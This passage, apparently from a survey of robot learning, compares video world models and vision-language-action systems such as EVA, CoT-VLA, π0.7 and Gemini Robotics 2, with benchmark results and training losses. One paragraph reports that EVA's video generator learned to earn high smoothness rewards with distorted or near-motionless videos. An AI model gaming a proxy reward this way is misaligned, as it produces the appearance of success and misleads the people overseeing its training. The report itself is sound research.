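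On a physical robot, the researchers moved the target object while the arm was already moving toward it. Vidarc succeeded in 40% of these trials, while its predecessor Vidar, which lacks this feedback, succeeded in none. π0.5, a successor to π0 that generates no video, succeeded in 48%, although Vidarc had the higher average across all the physical tests (56% to 41%). Vidarc cut the wait before the next movement from 34.3 seconds to 3.0, but it was still slow, needing 24.2 seconds of computing for 6.4 seconds of movement.

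In January 2026, the robotics company 1X put a similar design into a product, its humanoid robot NEO. 1X's *From Video to Action* describes a "world model" that serves as NEO's policy. A user speaks or types a prompt, the model generates a video of NEO doing the task, starting from what its cameras currently show, and an inverse dynamics model translates the video into movement. 1X argues that a robot with a human-like body can make better use of videos of people, and reports that NEO can handle new objects and tasks without pretraining on large amounts of robot data.

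The company's chief executive went further in a press release, AAP's *1X Unveils Paradigm Shift In Humanoid AI*, calling this the start of NEO's ability to teach itself almost anything. According to TestingCatalog's *1x unveils 1xwm world model for neo robot platform*, the initial release went only to a limited group, mainly for research, and each video took about 11 seconds to generate. The underlying video model has 14 billion weights, and 1X adapted it to NEO's body.

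### EVA: rewarding videos that a robot can follow

The generators in UniPi and Vidarc learned to reproduce recorded videos. EVA, first released in March 2026, adds reinforcement learning, with a reward based on the commands a video would produce. In *Aligning Video World Models with Executable Robot Actions via Inverse Dynamics Rewards*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) started with a 14-billion-weight video generator that they had already trained on robot demonstrations. They separately trained and then froze an inverse dynamics model, which infers the robot's joint positions from a few neighbouring frames.

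In each round of training, the generator makes eight videos from the same camera view and instruction. The inverse dynamics model converts every video into a series of joint positions, and software calculates the speed, the acceleration and the jerk, which is the rate at which acceleration changes. The reward is

R = −(0.5 · P_jerk + 0.25 · P_acceleration + 2 · P_speed limit + 1 · P_acceleration limit)

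where P_jerk and P_acceleration penalise uneven movement, and the last two terms penalise only the amount by which a command exceeds the robot's limits. Training makes a video more likely if its reward is above the average of its group of eight, in proportion to

(R − group average) / group standard deviation

and less likely if its reward is below it. A further penalty keeps the generator close to its original behaviour.

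In the gripper example, this reward detects a position error in one frame but not the same error in every frame. If the gripper should be at 0, 20, 40 and 60 mm in four frames, it moves 20 mm each time, and both acceleration and jerk are zero. If the generator draws the third position 8 mm too far along, the positions are 0, 20, 48 and 60 mm and the movements are 20, 28 and 12 mm. The accelerations are then +8 and −16 and the jerk is −24, which gives a clear penalty. If all four positions are 8 mm too far along, every movement is still 20 mm and the penalty is zero, even though the gripper will miss the handle.

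In a blind evaluation, human raters found the robot's motion believable in 91.4% of EVA's videos, up from 70.5% before the reinforcement learning. Ratings for contact with objects rose only from 83.3% to 86.2%, and ratings for following the instruction fell by one point. One would expect this pattern from a reward for smoothness that contains no information about the task.

The task success rate rose less than visual quality did. It rose from 45.8% to 52.3% over 21 simulated tasks, and by 6.5 to 7.5 percentage points on three groups of LIBERO tasks. Wang and colleagues also report gains on a physical two-armed robot, including on tasks absent from training. The gain was 6.2 points with a second inverse dynamics model that was not used to compute the reward, so the generator had not just learned to exploit quirks of the first model.

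Two comparisons on three of the tasks help explain the improvement. Smoothing the commands after decoding them did not help (51.7% success, against 53.0% without it), which suggests that errors in the video caused more failures than jitter alone. Generating four videos with the original generator and executing the one with the highest reward raised success to 63.3%, close to the 65.0% that EVA reached with a single video. Choosing among the original generator's videos can therefore provide much of EVA's benefit, but it requires generating four each time.

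EVA's training rewards videos that show motion a robot could carry out, but no robot moves during training. The reward is calculated from another network's estimate of the commands and from fixed limits on motion. After prolonged training, the generator began to earn high rewards with flawed videos. Some showed impossible contacts or distorted robots, and in others the arm hardly moved, because a motionless arm counts as perfectly smooth. Wang and colleagues used a separate set of examples to check whether the robot still looked intact and made progress on the task, and they stopped training before such failures became persistent.

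### Whether the video or the translation fails

When a system of this kind fails, either the video showed the wrong movement or the inverse dynamics model inferred the wrong movement from a good video. Zhao and colleagues separated these causes by keeping one inverse dynamics model frozen and changing only the source of its frames. They had trained it on 9,637 hours of mostly robot data. For any two frames, it estimates where the gripper starts and ends in the image, how much closer to or further from the camera it moves, how it turns and whether it closes. Ordinary geometry then converts these estimates into a movement for the particular robot, as in the calculation with pixels above. A version that predicted positions in the robot's own coordinates fitted its training data better but succeeded in 0.0% of trials on unseen tasks, compared with 29.2% for the version that used image positions,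 because the robot's coordinates change from one set-up to another.

The researchers then tested two video generators, Wan2.2 and an earlier model from NVIDIA's Cosmos series, on LIBERO tasks that were not in the robot training data for either the generators or the inverse dynamics model.

| Source of the movement | Success on unseen LIBERO tasks |
|---|---|
| Recorded commands, replayed directly | 72.3% |
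| Recorded video, through the inverse dynamics model | 57.0% |
| Video from Wan2.2 | 0.3% |
| Video from Cosmos | 0.4% |
| Video from Wan2.2 after retraining | 47.0% |
| Video from Cosmos after retraining | 51.7% |

Translating video into robot commands lowered the success rate by about 15 points, and replacing recorded video with generated video eliminated nearly all the rest. The generators reached only 4.6% and 5.9% even when they were allowed up to 50 videos from the same starting position and one working video counted as a success. Yet human raters found three quarters of the generated videos plausible and thought about two thirds showed a completed task.

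The jump to 47.0% came from retraining the video generator, while the inverse dynamics model stayed frozen throughout. If g is the inverse dynamics model, o the current frame, f the recorded future frame, f̂ the generated one and a the recorded action, the added training loss is, in simplified form,

loss = ‖g(o, f̂) − g(o, f)‖² + ‖g(o, f̂) − a‖²

The first term penalises any difference between the actions inferred from the generated and recorded frames, and the second penalises any difference between the action inferred from the generated frame and the true action. Training traces each error back through g to the pixels that caused it, so it makes a large correction to a misplaced gripper and almost none to a misplaced patch of wall. Unlike EVA's reward, this loss penalises a smooth movement to the wrong place, but it requires recordings with known actions.

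The same model was used to train the generator and to score it, which could have inflated the result, so Zhao and colleagues repeated the scoring on LIBERO-Plus with two other inverse dynamics models. Success rose from 1.8% to 26.8% with one and from 0.9% to 30.8% with the other, similar to the rise from 0.5% to 29.9% with the original. They also repaired parts of failed videos by pasting in the recorded pixels. Success rose from 1.5% to 3.0% when they repaired the background, to 18.5% when they repaired the gripper, and to 32.0% when they repaired the area where gripper and object meet. In these tests the video was clearly the main problem, and the worst errors were in a small part of the picture.

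Visual noise can also make translation fail. When Zhao and colleagues added it to recorded LIBERO-Plus videos, replaying the original commands still worked 83.8% of the time, but their inverse dynamics model succeeded in 0.0% of trials. Translation is also less accurate when most of the arm is out of the camera's view. *StableIDM* (Li, Jing and colleagues, 2026) reports that the average error of Vidar's inverse dynamics model was 0.163 with much of the arm visible and 0.573 with little of it visible. The StableIDM model uses earlier frames to fill in what is missing, and adding it to a video-driven robot system raised grasping success by 11.5%.

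The near-zero scores also apply only to unfamiliar tasks. In a separate test, Zhao and colleagues trained Wan2.2 on 50 demonstrations of each target task, without the new loss, and success rose from 3.0% to 50.0%. The generator could draw movements that a robot can follow once it had trained on the task, but it failed to transfer that ability to new tasks. Such transfer was the main benefit Du and colleagues had hoped to gain from video.

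## CoT-VLA: a robot model that draws its next goal before moving

UniPi used one network to generate images of the future and another to turn them into commands. CoT-VLA, which researchers at NVIDIA, Stanford and MIT released in March 2025, does both with the same network. Given a camera image and an instruction, it first generates a picture of how the scene should look a moment later, then a short sequence of commands to reach that state. In *CoT-VLA*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2025) called this visual chain of thought, after the practice of having a language model write out intermediate steps before its answer.

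### Drawing, then moving

In each cycle the network produces two samples. In the notation used earlier, with f now a single frame n steps ahead, they are

f̂ ~ p(f | o, ℓ)

a ~ p(a | o, ℓ, f̂)

where f̂ is the network's drawing of that frame and ~ means "sampled from". For the cup, f̂ might show the gripper closed around the handle, and a would be ten small movements towards it. The robot carries out all ten, its camera takes a new image, and the cycle starts again. CoT-VLA therefore works in a closed loop, unlike UniPi, although it can't react to anything that happens during a chunk.

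As with UniPi, drawing the future first would not help a perfect model, so any benefit must come from easier learning or more training data.

Zhao, Lu and colleagues built CoT-VLA from VILA-U, a model with 7 billion weights that could already read and generate both text and images. VILA-U divides a picture of 256 by 256 pixels into a grid of 256 positions and describes each with four tokens. The first gives a rough approximation, and each of the others corrects some of the remaining error. CoT-VLA sorts each value in a robot action into a bin and represents that bin as a token, as the PaLM-E version of RT-2 does. Each action has seven values, so a chunk of ten actions is 70 tokens.

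CoT-VLA uses different patterns of attention, the operation through which a transformer uses some tokens when it computes others, for images and actions. Text and image tokens have causal attention, so each depends only on earlier ones and the network generates the picture one position at a time. The network uses full attention for actions, which lets all 70 action tokens draw on one another, and it predicts them in a single pass.

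CoT-VLA takes a photograph and a written request, then generates image tokens before robot actions. An engineer who stopped it after the image tokens would have an image editor instead of a robot policy. RT-2 could similarly produce either text or robot commands, but not images.

### Learning from video without commands

The training loss is the sum of an image loss and an action loss:

loss = − Σ log p(image tokens of f | o, ℓ) − log p(a | o, ℓ, f)

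The image loss requires only a caption and two frames from the same video. A captioned clip of a person opening a drawer is enough, even if nobody recorded the person's joint positions. Only the action loss needs recorded commands. *SUAVE* (2026) lists CoT-VLA among the models that cannot train on video without action labels, but this is true only of CoT-VLA's action step.

Zhao, Lu and colleagues used two collections of such video, EPIC-KITCHENS and Something-Something V2, which show people handling everyday objects. Together these made up only about 7% of the training mixture, and the rest was recordings of robots. Pretraining on the whole mixture raised average success on a physical Franka robot arm from 53.7% to 78.8%. The researchers did not test the mixture without the human videos, so how much the unlabelled video contributed is unknown.

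The action loss also creates a mismatch between training and run time. The network learns to choose actions from the recorded future frame, but at run time it has only its own drawing, and it has not learned to handle errors in that drawing.

### Results in simulation and on robots

Zhao, Lu and colleagues compared CoT-VLA with OpenVLA and with Octo, a policy trained on many robot datasets but not built on a vision-language model. The simulated tests used the four LIBERO task groups, with 500 attempts per group for each of three training runs. The Bridge tests used a physical arm, with ten attempts per category and partial credit. All numbers are percentages.

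| Test | Octo | OpenVLA | CoT-VLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO: spatial layouts | 78.9 | 84.7 | 87.5 |
| LIBERO: objects | 85.7 | 88.4 | 91.6 |
| LIBERO: goals | 84.6 | 79.2 | 87.6 |
| LIBERO: long tasks | 51.1 | 53.7 | 69.0 |
| Bridge: cluttered scene | 35 | 75 | 65 |
| Bridge: new object heights | 10 | 45 | 60 |
| Bridge: unfamiliar instruction | 0 | 40 | 50 |
| Bridge: choosing the named object | 40 | 75 | 70 |

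CoT-VLA averaged 81.1% on LIBERO, against 76.5% for OpenVLA, and most of the difference came from the long tasks. In videos of failed attempts, the baselines sometimes carried out the wrong task when two tasks began with similar scenes. CoT-VLA followed instructions better, which the researchers attribute to the model drawing the requested outcome before it moves.

The results on physical robots were less consistent. The paper's summary reports a 17% advantage over the best earlier VLA, but on the Bridge tests CoT-VLA averaged 61% and OpenVLA 59%, a negligible difference with so few attempts. The researchers blame the two lower scores on failed grasps caused by action chunking rather than on bad pictures. CoT-VLA had the highest average across six tasks with the Franka arm, although a small diffusion policy with no pretraining did best on tasks with only one instruction.

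The Bridge tests also included a system by Black, Nakamoto and colleagues, in which a separate image editor draws the goal. The editor's pictures looked better than CoT-VLA's, but the system averaged only 25%. The two systems differ in too many ways for this result to prove that sharing a network helps, though it is another case in which better-looking pictures did not produce better control.

### What the picture contributes

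To isolate the effect of drawing a goal image, Zhao, Lu and colleagues began with a version of VILA-U that predicted one action at a time and drew no image. They then added action chunks, full attention for actions and finally the goal image, and tested each version on two LIBERO task groups. Success rose with each addition. Part of CoT-VLA's lead over OpenVLA therefore comes from chunking and attention, but the goal image also contributed.

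A second experiment replaced CoT-VLA's drawn goal images with correct ones. The researchers chose two unfamiliar tasks that each combined two steps, such as moving a toy vegetable onto a particular book, and recorded one demonstration of each to get the correct images. CoT-VLA succeeded in one of ten attempts with its own drawings and five of ten with the correct images. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that the drawings were a major weakness on new tasks and that the action step could benefit from better ones. The experiment doesn't show whether the drawn image causes the action in ordinary use.

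CoT-VLA has to generate the 256 positions of its goal image in sequence before it can predict any action, which made it about seven times slower on average than predicting actions directly.

### Motion before appearance

FlowVLA, from August 2025, adds a step before the picture. Most of a scene stays the same from one frame to the next, so a network can get a low loss by copying the background without learning how things move. Zhong, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *FlowVLA*, had the network predict optical flow first, which gives the direction and speed of every pixel. If m is this motion, the prediction becomes

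p(m, f | o, ℓ) = p(m | o, ℓ) · p(f | o, m, ℓ)

The researchers turned the motion, m, into a colour image, with hue for direction and stronger colour for faster movement. This let the same tokeniser process both motion and camera images, so the transformer needed no new parts.

On ten long LIBERO tasks, FlowVLA succeeded 73.0% of the time, compared with 64.0% without the motion step. FlowVLA makes these visual predictions only during pretraining. Zhong and colleagues then trained it to output actions alone, so the robot doesn't wait for a picture. A survey, *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026), similarly distinguishes CoT-VLA, which uses a goal image to choose its actions, from models that predict images as extra training. FlowVLA's result agrees with evidence from Yu and colleagues that a policy can benefit from learning about future frames without generating any.

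### Text, picture and action together

CoT-VLA generates its picture before its actions. dVLA, from September 2025, generates text, picture and actions together, with one diffusion process. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *dVLA*, converted all three into tokens, using FAST for the actions. The diffusion here hides tokens instead of adding numerical noise. In training, software replaces a random share t of the tokens with blanks, and the network learns to restore them:

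loss = − (1/t) · Σ log p(xᵢ | x with blanks), summed over the blank tokens i

At run time, dVLA starts with the picture, text and actions all blank and fills them in over several steps. The text names the next subtask, such as "pick up the toy blue car". dVLA averaged 96.4% on LIBERO, compared with 89.8% for a version that generated only actions. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the picture from that of the text. Wen and colleagues also report a 27.4-point lead over CoT-VLA, but they used CoT-VLA's score on long tasks, 69.0%, instead of its average. The correct lead is 15.3 points.

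In two of dVLA's failed attempts in simulation, the picture it generated showed the failure instead of a successful next step. In one, an object became stuck between the gripper and the edge of a box. In the other, the arm moved in the wrong direction and struggled to return.

The training method may explain this. In some training examples the actions are visible and the picture is blank, so the network has to learn what a given movement will lead to. At run time, picture and action tokens can influence each other while the network fills them in, so if the actions are heading for a mistake, the picture can come to show it. The two examples suggest that dVLA's pictures are more than stock images of success and may contain information about what its commands will do. That would be useful for safety, since software could inspect the picture and stop the robot before it moved.

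Wen and colleagues also say that dVLA can prevent unsafe actions, but they did not test this. In both examples, the robot carried out the bad movement anyway. They don't report how often the pictures showed a failure in advance, showed success before a failure, or showed a failure that never happened. The LIBERO pictures also show the scene only about five steps ahead. If an object is already stuck, it will probably still be stuck five steps later, and a copy of the current camera image would predict that just as well. A convincing test would compare dVLA's pictures with such copies over many attempts, including some where the failure had not yet begun when the network drew the picture.

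### Alternating words and pictures

ThinkingVLA, released in June 2026, goes back to a fixed order but puts text on both sides of the picture. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking VLA*, built it on the architecture of π0.5. It generates:

1. a short text about what should change next
2. a picture of the scene after that change
3. a second text about the movement needed to get there
4. the actions, which a separate expert produces by flow matching

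In the cup example, the first text might be "the gripper should close on the handle" and the second "the arm must move left and grasp." Lu and colleagues produced the training texts by showing another AI model the current and future frames from each recording and asking it to explain the change.

They tested the full sequence against shorter ones on five tasks with a physical two-armed robot, with 20 attempts at each. The full version, which had both a picture and a written subtask, succeeded in 85% of attempts, compared with 67% for a version with only the picture and 69% for one with only the written subtask. All versions succeeded in 90% of attempts at hanging up a cup, a single-step task, and the differences came mainly from longer tasks, such as preparing breakfast.

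### Reducing the delay

ThinkingVLA's additional steps make it slower, although it can skip the texts when speed matters. In *UniviewVLA*, also from June 2026, Xu, Zhang and colleagues instead used fewer tokens for the picture. They wanted a robot to cope with objects hidden from its two cameras, so they trained a network to predict how the scene would soon look from angles where the robot has no camera. Generating a full view took 625 tokens and six to seven seconds.

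Most of those tokens describe things that are not moving, so the researchers compared the tokens at each position in consecutive frames and kept the 16 that changed most. They trained the network to generate only these, which cut the delay to 0.2–0.3 seconds per view. The network tries several angles and uses the one that leaves the least uncertainty about the next action. On six simulated tasks with hidden objects, the success rate rose from 40.0% to 73.3%. A third physical camera at a fixed angle gave 66.3%.

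The 16 tokens no longer form a complete picture that a person could check. *PLaW-VLA* (2026) drops the picture and predicts compressed descriptions of future states before choosing actions. Other designs keep the picture but reduce the wait for it. *APIVOT* (2026), a planning model, generates visual tokens only when they help check a step. In *PRIME W0* (2026), a small separate model draws the goal from the previous camera image while the main network processes the current one. The delay is roughly the longer of the two models' running times instead of their sum, but the goal is based on a slightly old image. *Thinking in Text and Images* (2026) warns that generated images can go out of date when the scene changes, which makes them risky without a real-time safety monitor.

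### Pictures or rough movements

*ACoT-VLA* (January 2026) argues that a picture is the wrong intermediate step, however quickly it is generated, because words and images guide movement only indirectly. A picture of the gripper around the handle shows where the arm should end up but not how to get there. The paper proposes reasoning in coarse actions instead. Its network first generates a rough path, typically 15 movements that each span two recorded frames, and then uses that path to produce ten precise commands. Another component extracts hints about movement from the vision-language model's hidden layers.

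The design builds on π0.5 and raised its average from 96.9% to 98.5% on LIBERO and from 61.0% to 66.7% on physical robots. The best evidence is a test that controls for size. Doubling π0.5's action expert from 300 to 600 million weights left its success on LIBERO-Plus almost unchanged, at 74.9%. Dividing the same number of weights and denoising steps between a rough path and the final commands raised it to 83.9%, so the benefit came from the intermediate step rather than a larger network. The benefit was much smaller when the models were trained only on ordinary LIBERO and then tested with the LIBERO-Plus changes. The complete ACoT-VLA scored 86.6% and π0.5 scored 85.7%.

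These results show that rough movements help, but not that they help more than pictures. *ACoT-VLA* compares its 98.5% with CoT-VLA's 81.1%, but π0.5 already scored far higher than CoT-VLA without a rough path. A fair test would compare a drawn goal with a rough path on the same base model, and the *ACoT-VLA* experiments don't include this comparison.

Pictures also have two advantages over rough paths. A network can learn to draw goals from any captioned video, but it needs recorded commands to learn rough paths in the form *ACoT-VLA* uses. A picture can also show the scene as well as the movement. UniviewVLA's gains seem to have come from predicting views of hidden objects, since its 40.0% baseline had also been trained to predict future frames.

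ThinkingVLA's results partly support both sides. Adding pictures and text to a π0.5-style model helped, but the most useful text came after the picture and named the next movement. Removing that text lowered success from 85% to 70%, while removing the text before the picture lowered it only to 79%. A goal image may work best when the network also has an explicit step for turning it into movement.

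## π0.7: an image generator that sets goals for a robot

π0.7, which Physical Intelligence presented in April 2026, gets its goal images from a separate image generator, whereas CoT-VLA generates them inside the network that moves the robot. The generator is an adapted version of BAGEL, an open model that can also make and edit ordinary pictures. Strictly, π0.7 is the name of the VLA that controls the arm. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin et al., 2026) describes two more networks that supply this VLA with instructions and pictures.

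### Three networks at run time

| Component | Weights | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-level policy | about 5 billion | camera images, the task, earlier subtasks | a short text naming the next subtask |
| World model (from BAGEL) | 14 billion | current camera images, the subtask, labels for speed and quality | up to three pictures, one per camera |
| VLA | about 5 billion | recent camera images, joint positions, the task, the subtask, the pictures, the labels | a chunk of 50 movement commands |

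If someone asks for the cup on the shelf, the high-level policy might write "pick up the cup". The world model then draws how the scene should look from the front camera and the camera on each wrist once the gripper holds the cup. The front view shows where objects should be, and the wrist views show how the gripper should hold them. The VLA compares these subgoal images with the current camera images and produces the movement by flow matching. It outputs target positions for the joints or the gripper, and a conventional controller drives the motors towards them. A person can take over from the high-level policy and give the subtasks by voice, which Ai and colleagues call coaching.

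Like an image editor, the world model samples from p(f | o, ℓ), here with the subtask as ℓ. It never receives a proposed movement.

The image generator draws new pictures whenever the subtask changes, or four seconds after the last set. A set takes 1.25 seconds on four NVIDIA H100 chips, while the VLA needs at most 0.127 seconds on one. CoT-VLA has to finish its picture before it can move, but π0.7's VLA keeps using the old pictures until the new ones arrive. The robot carries out 15 or 25 steps of each chunk, which takes at most half a second at 50 steps per second, so the VLA may plan eight or more chunks towards the same pictures. By the time they are replaced, those pictures can reflect a view more than five seconds old. The VLA also receives live camera images, so it may notice if someone has moved the cup in the meantime.

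Customers can run the company's models without owning such chips. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) announced a test service in October that lets customers train the company's latest models on their own recordings and control robots from the cloud. Some early users had trouble with their network connections.

### From BAGEL to a source of goals

ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, released BAGEL in 2025. *Emerging Properties in Unified Multimodal Pretraining* (Deng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes how it combines two copies of a language model, each with 7 billion weights. One copy handles text and the content of images, and the other draws. They share attention at every layer, so the drawing copy can use what the other has computed about the request. BAGEL writes text one token at a time and makes pictures by a form of flow matching.

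The two halves have separate weights because, in a trial with a smaller language model, this gave a lower training loss than a single shared set. The gap was largest for drawing. Deng and colleagues suggest that learning to understand images and learning to draw them push the weights toward different values. π0's designers found something similar with motor commands.

BAGEL had learned from 1.6 billion captioned images and 45 million sequences taken from video, and it could already predict future frames. To make it generate goals for a robot, Ai and colleagues trained it further on robot recordings and first-person videos. Annotators had divided these recordings into segments and labelled each with a subtask, such as "open the fridge door". The target image is always the last frame of the segment.

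If g* stands for the target pictures in compressed form, ε for random noise and k for a number between 0 and 1, the training mixture is

gₖ = (1 − k) · ε + k · g*

and the flow-matching loss, in simplified form, is

loss = ‖v(gₖ, k, o, ℓ, m) − (g* − ε)‖²

where v is the network's output, o the current camera images, ℓ the subtask and m the labels for speed, quality and mistakes. At run time the world model takes 25 steps to get from noise to a finished set of pictures.

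Suppose a segment labelled "pick up the cup" runs from second 3 to second 7 of a recording. The target is the frame at second 7, whether the input comes from second 3 or second 6. So if the world model redraws the picture halfway through a subtask, the new picture should still show the same end state. The method depends on accurate segment boundaries. If an annotator ends the segment two seconds late, the target for "pick up the cup" may show the cup already halfway to the shelf. Ai and colleagues found that label quality, especially timing, had a large effect on the pictures.

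The loss has no term for whether the robot can reach the goal, but the quality labels partly compensate for this. At run time the software always specifies the highest quality score and no mistakes, so the world model should generate an image of the outcome of a good attempt.

### SuSIE, the source of the idea

Ai and colleagues adapted a ready-made image editor, an idea they took from SuSIE and don't present as new. In SuSIE, a 2023 system by Black and colleagues, an adapted InstructPix2Pix drew subgoals for a separate policy. That policy received no text, so the picture had to convey the whole instruction.

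On nine tasks with a physical arm, SuSIE succeeded in 71 of 90 attempts. RT-2-X, a version of RT-2 with 55 billion weights, trained on far more robot data, succeeded in 43. A reconstruction of UniPi succeeded in only 3, because objects and the gripper often changed inconsistently between the frames of its videos. Black and colleagues had to rebuild UniPi without its weights, which were not public, so the comparison is somewhat unfair to UniPi.

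A similar policy that was given a real photograph of the finished task instead of SuSIE's drawings succeeded in 57 of 90 attempts, fewer than with the drawings. Most of the difference came from a plastic bell pepper almost as wide as the gripper. The robot put it in the right container in 10 of 20 attempts with drawn subgoals and in 1 of 20 with the photograph. A picture of the next moment can show how to hold a cup, which a photograph of the cup already on the shelf doesn't. π0.7's subgoals fall between the two because they show the end of a subtask.

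The image editor's training also mattered. A version of SuSIE's editor trained from random weights consistently drew poor pictures. With a version trained on robot recordings but not on videos of people, the robot succeeded with the bell pepper in 6 of 20 attempts instead of 10. Errors in the background of a picture did little harm, apparently because the policy attended mainly to the gripper and the object.

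Black and colleagues pointed out that training the two parts separately gives the editor no information about what the policy can do, so it may produce a goal that the policy can't reach.

### Teaching the VLA to use the pictures

Ai and colleagues addressed part of this problem in the VLA's training. They used the world model to generate many subgoal images and added them to the training examples alongside real future frames. This could make the VLA more tolerant of flaws in generated images, whereas CoT-VLA's action step had no such training. The world model was still not trained to account for the VLA's limits.

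A quarter of the real frames showed the end of the segment, as the world model's own targets did, and the rest came from random moments in the next four seconds.

Only a quarter of the training examples included subgoal images. With a picture of the future available, predicting the action is close to inverse dynamics (inferring the action that leads from one state to another), and the VLA learned this much faster than the ordinary task. Because most examples had no picture, π0.7 can also work without the world model. The researchers removed the written subtask from 30% of the examples with pictures, so in about 7.5% of all examples the VLA had to infer the current step from the picture and, at most, a general description of the task.

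### Runs with and without generated images

Because of this training, Ai and colleagues could test the same VLA with the world model on or off. They show most results as bar charts without printed values, so the table gives the direction of each effect.

| Test | Effect of adding generated images |
|---|---|
| Indirect instructions, such as "pick up the fruit on the largest plate" | higher success rate |
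| Moving food from the microwave to the fridge | large gain, which the researchers call critical |
| Folding towels and T-shirts with two large UR5e industrial arms | significant gain |
| Loading and emptying an air fryer and toasting a bagel, with coaching | further gain |
| New short tasks: pressing a coffee plunger, scooping rice, wiping office supplies, spinning a fan | roughly none |

The fridge test, in which the robot had to move a plate from the microwave to the fridge, shows the influence of the pictures most clearly. The robot data included many examples of moving food from the fridge to the microwave, but none of the reverse. A policy trained on such data tends to ignore the instruction and repeat the usual sequence. The scoring gave one point each for opening and closing both doors, taking the plate out of the microwave and putting it in the fridge. Earlier models struggled, and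 π0.7 did much better with pictures than without them. The VLA's weights were the same in both conditions, so the difference came from the pictures. The world model can't issue motor commands, but its pictures helped determine whether the robot followed the instruction.

In the folding test, the pictures helped the VLA control an unfamiliar body. Physical Intelligence had recorded people operating small, light robot arms to fold laundry, but never the heavy UR5e arms, which need a different grasp. With generated images, π0.7 folded a T-shirt in 80% of attempts and earned 85.6% of the available points. Ten experienced operators, who were also folding a shirt with these arms for the first time, succeeded 80.6% of the time. Ai and colleagues think the world model can infer from the small robot's recordings what a suitable grasp would look like on the large one. The gain fits that explanation,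 but it also fits a simpler one, that the pictures just make the next fold clearer.

Pictures made little difference to the short tasks, perhaps because an instruction such as "press the plunger" leaves little for a picture to add. Some of π0.7's best-known results also don't depend on the world model. In making espresso and building boxes, the VLA matched specialist models trained by reinforcement learning. These gains came from labels for speed and quality and from recordings of earlier models performing tasks.

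Using the pictures also adds a network almost three times the size of the VLA. The tests show that pictures can pass useful knowledge from BAGEL to the robot, but they can't show whether pictures are the best way to do it. A text model of the same size might have helped as much by writing more detailed instructions.

### How new the air fryer task was

Physical Intelligence's most prominent example of a new skill was loading a sweet potato into an air fryer. Given only that instruction, π0.7 completed part of the task after a few false starts, and it did much better with step-by-step coaching. The researchers then trained the high-level policy on the coaching instructions, after which the robot could do the task without a person's help, using generated subtasks and pictures.

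Physical Intelligence had not collected demonstrations of this task, but it searched the training data for anything related. According to *π0.7* (2026), its announcement of the model, the search found two episodes of a robot closing an air fryer and footage from DROID, a public collection of robot recordings. The company said all of these looked "quite different" from what its robot did in the experiments.

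The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* disputes this. In the DROID footage, a robot arm opens an air fryer drawer and puts a bottle inside, which is very close to putting in a sweet potato. The article compares the problem to data contamination in language models, where a test question was already in the training text.

Ai and colleagues concede that, with so much data, they can't be certain which tasks are new, because related skills may appear under other labels or as part of other tasks. They reply that they use "compositional generalisation" to mean recombining familiar pieces, and that a user benefits either way because the robot can do the task without new demonstrations. That is a reasonable answer about usefulness, but they give up the stronger claim that the task was new. The DROID footage shows a different robot and a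 different object, and a model that had memorised the task should not have needed coaching, so the footage doesn't show that π0.7 was simply replaying a memory either.

The doubt affects the evidence about pictures less. The VLA had the same training data whether the world model was on or off, so any air fryers in that data can't explain why it did better with pictures. The world model's training might explain it, though. Ai and colleagues mention that similar appliances appeared in their videos of people, and the world model learned from a selection of those videos. Its pictures of a loaded air fryer may depend as much on a few relevant clips as on BAGEL's general knowledge.

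## Gemini Robotics 2: one network or several

π0.7 needs three networks to control a robot, and Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2 family, which came out on 30 July 2026, also divides the work. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, presents three models:

- Gemini Robotics ER 2 (for "embodied reasoning") talks with people, plans tasks that last several minutes and tracks their progress.
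- Gemini Robotics 2 is a VLA for humanoids and two-armed robots.
- Gemini Robotics On-Device 2 is a smaller VLA that runs on the robot's own computer.

DeepMind made ER 2 from Gemini 3.5 Flash, a general-purpose model. The ER 2 model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Google DeepMind, 2026), lists text, images, video and audio as inputs but only text as output. The card for the smaller VLA, *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (Google DeepMind, 2026), lists only robot actions as output, so neither model makes pictures. The product page, *Gemini Robotics 2* (Google DeepMind), describes the reasoning model and the VLA as specialists that "operate as one powerful and versatile system".

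### One task through both models

The previous generation had the same division of labour. Its technical report, *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), follows the request "Pack the suitcase for a trip to London" through both models:

1. With the user's permission, the reasoning model looks up the travel itinerary and the weather forecast.
2. It writes a plan made of instructions such as "pack the rain jacket into the luggage" and sends them to the VLA.
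3. The VLA splits each instruction into pieces that take a few seconds, such as "pick up the rain jacket from the wardrobe". It can split these again, into motions such as "move the gripper to the left".
4. The VLA outputs the motor commands.
5. The reasoning model checks whether the step has succeeded and moves on to the next one.

The reasoning model keeps the overall plan as text. The VLA receives a sentence about a jacket but not the forecast that explains it, so only the reasoning model can drop the jacket from the plan if the forecast changes. The VLA does make small plans, however. In one trial without a reasoning model, a water bottle slipped from a humanoid's right hand and landed near its left. The VLA's next written thought was to pick up the bottle with the left hand.

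Developers declare a VLA or a navigation program as a tool that ER 2 can call, much as it calls Google Search (Hansen and Xu, 2026, *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*). ER 2 works with any VLA, and DeepMind also tested it with a person remotely operating the robot instead of a VLA. ER 2 can plan the next step while the robot is still moving.

ER 2 also has to judge from video when a step is finished. It was 91.3% accurate at finding the frame in which a key event happens, such as the moment to stop pouring coffee, with an average error of 0.96 seconds. At a pouring rate of 50 millilitres per second, that error amounts to about 48 millilitres of coffee. When it sorted frames into five levels of progress, it was right 57.4% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing if the levels were equally common.

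### Monolithic, dual-system and hierarchical designs

Kadam and Parsa distinguish three designs. In a monolithic design, one jointly trained network maps observations to actions. In a dual-system design, a slow reasoning network passes internal features to a fast control network. In a hierarchical design, one model gives another an explicit instruction, path or picture to follow.

| System | Design | What passes between the parts | How often each part runs | Trained together? |
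|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | monolithic | no single message, because the action expert has access to every layer | both parts for each chunk of actions | yes |
| GR00T N1 | dual-system | hidden features | slow part 10 times per second; fast part supplies 120 commands per second | yes |
| Helix | dual-system | one list of numbers | slow part 7–9 times per second; fast part 200 times | yes |
| Hi Robot | hierarchical | a subtask in English | planner about once per second, or when the user speaks; π0 supplies up to 50 commands per second | no |
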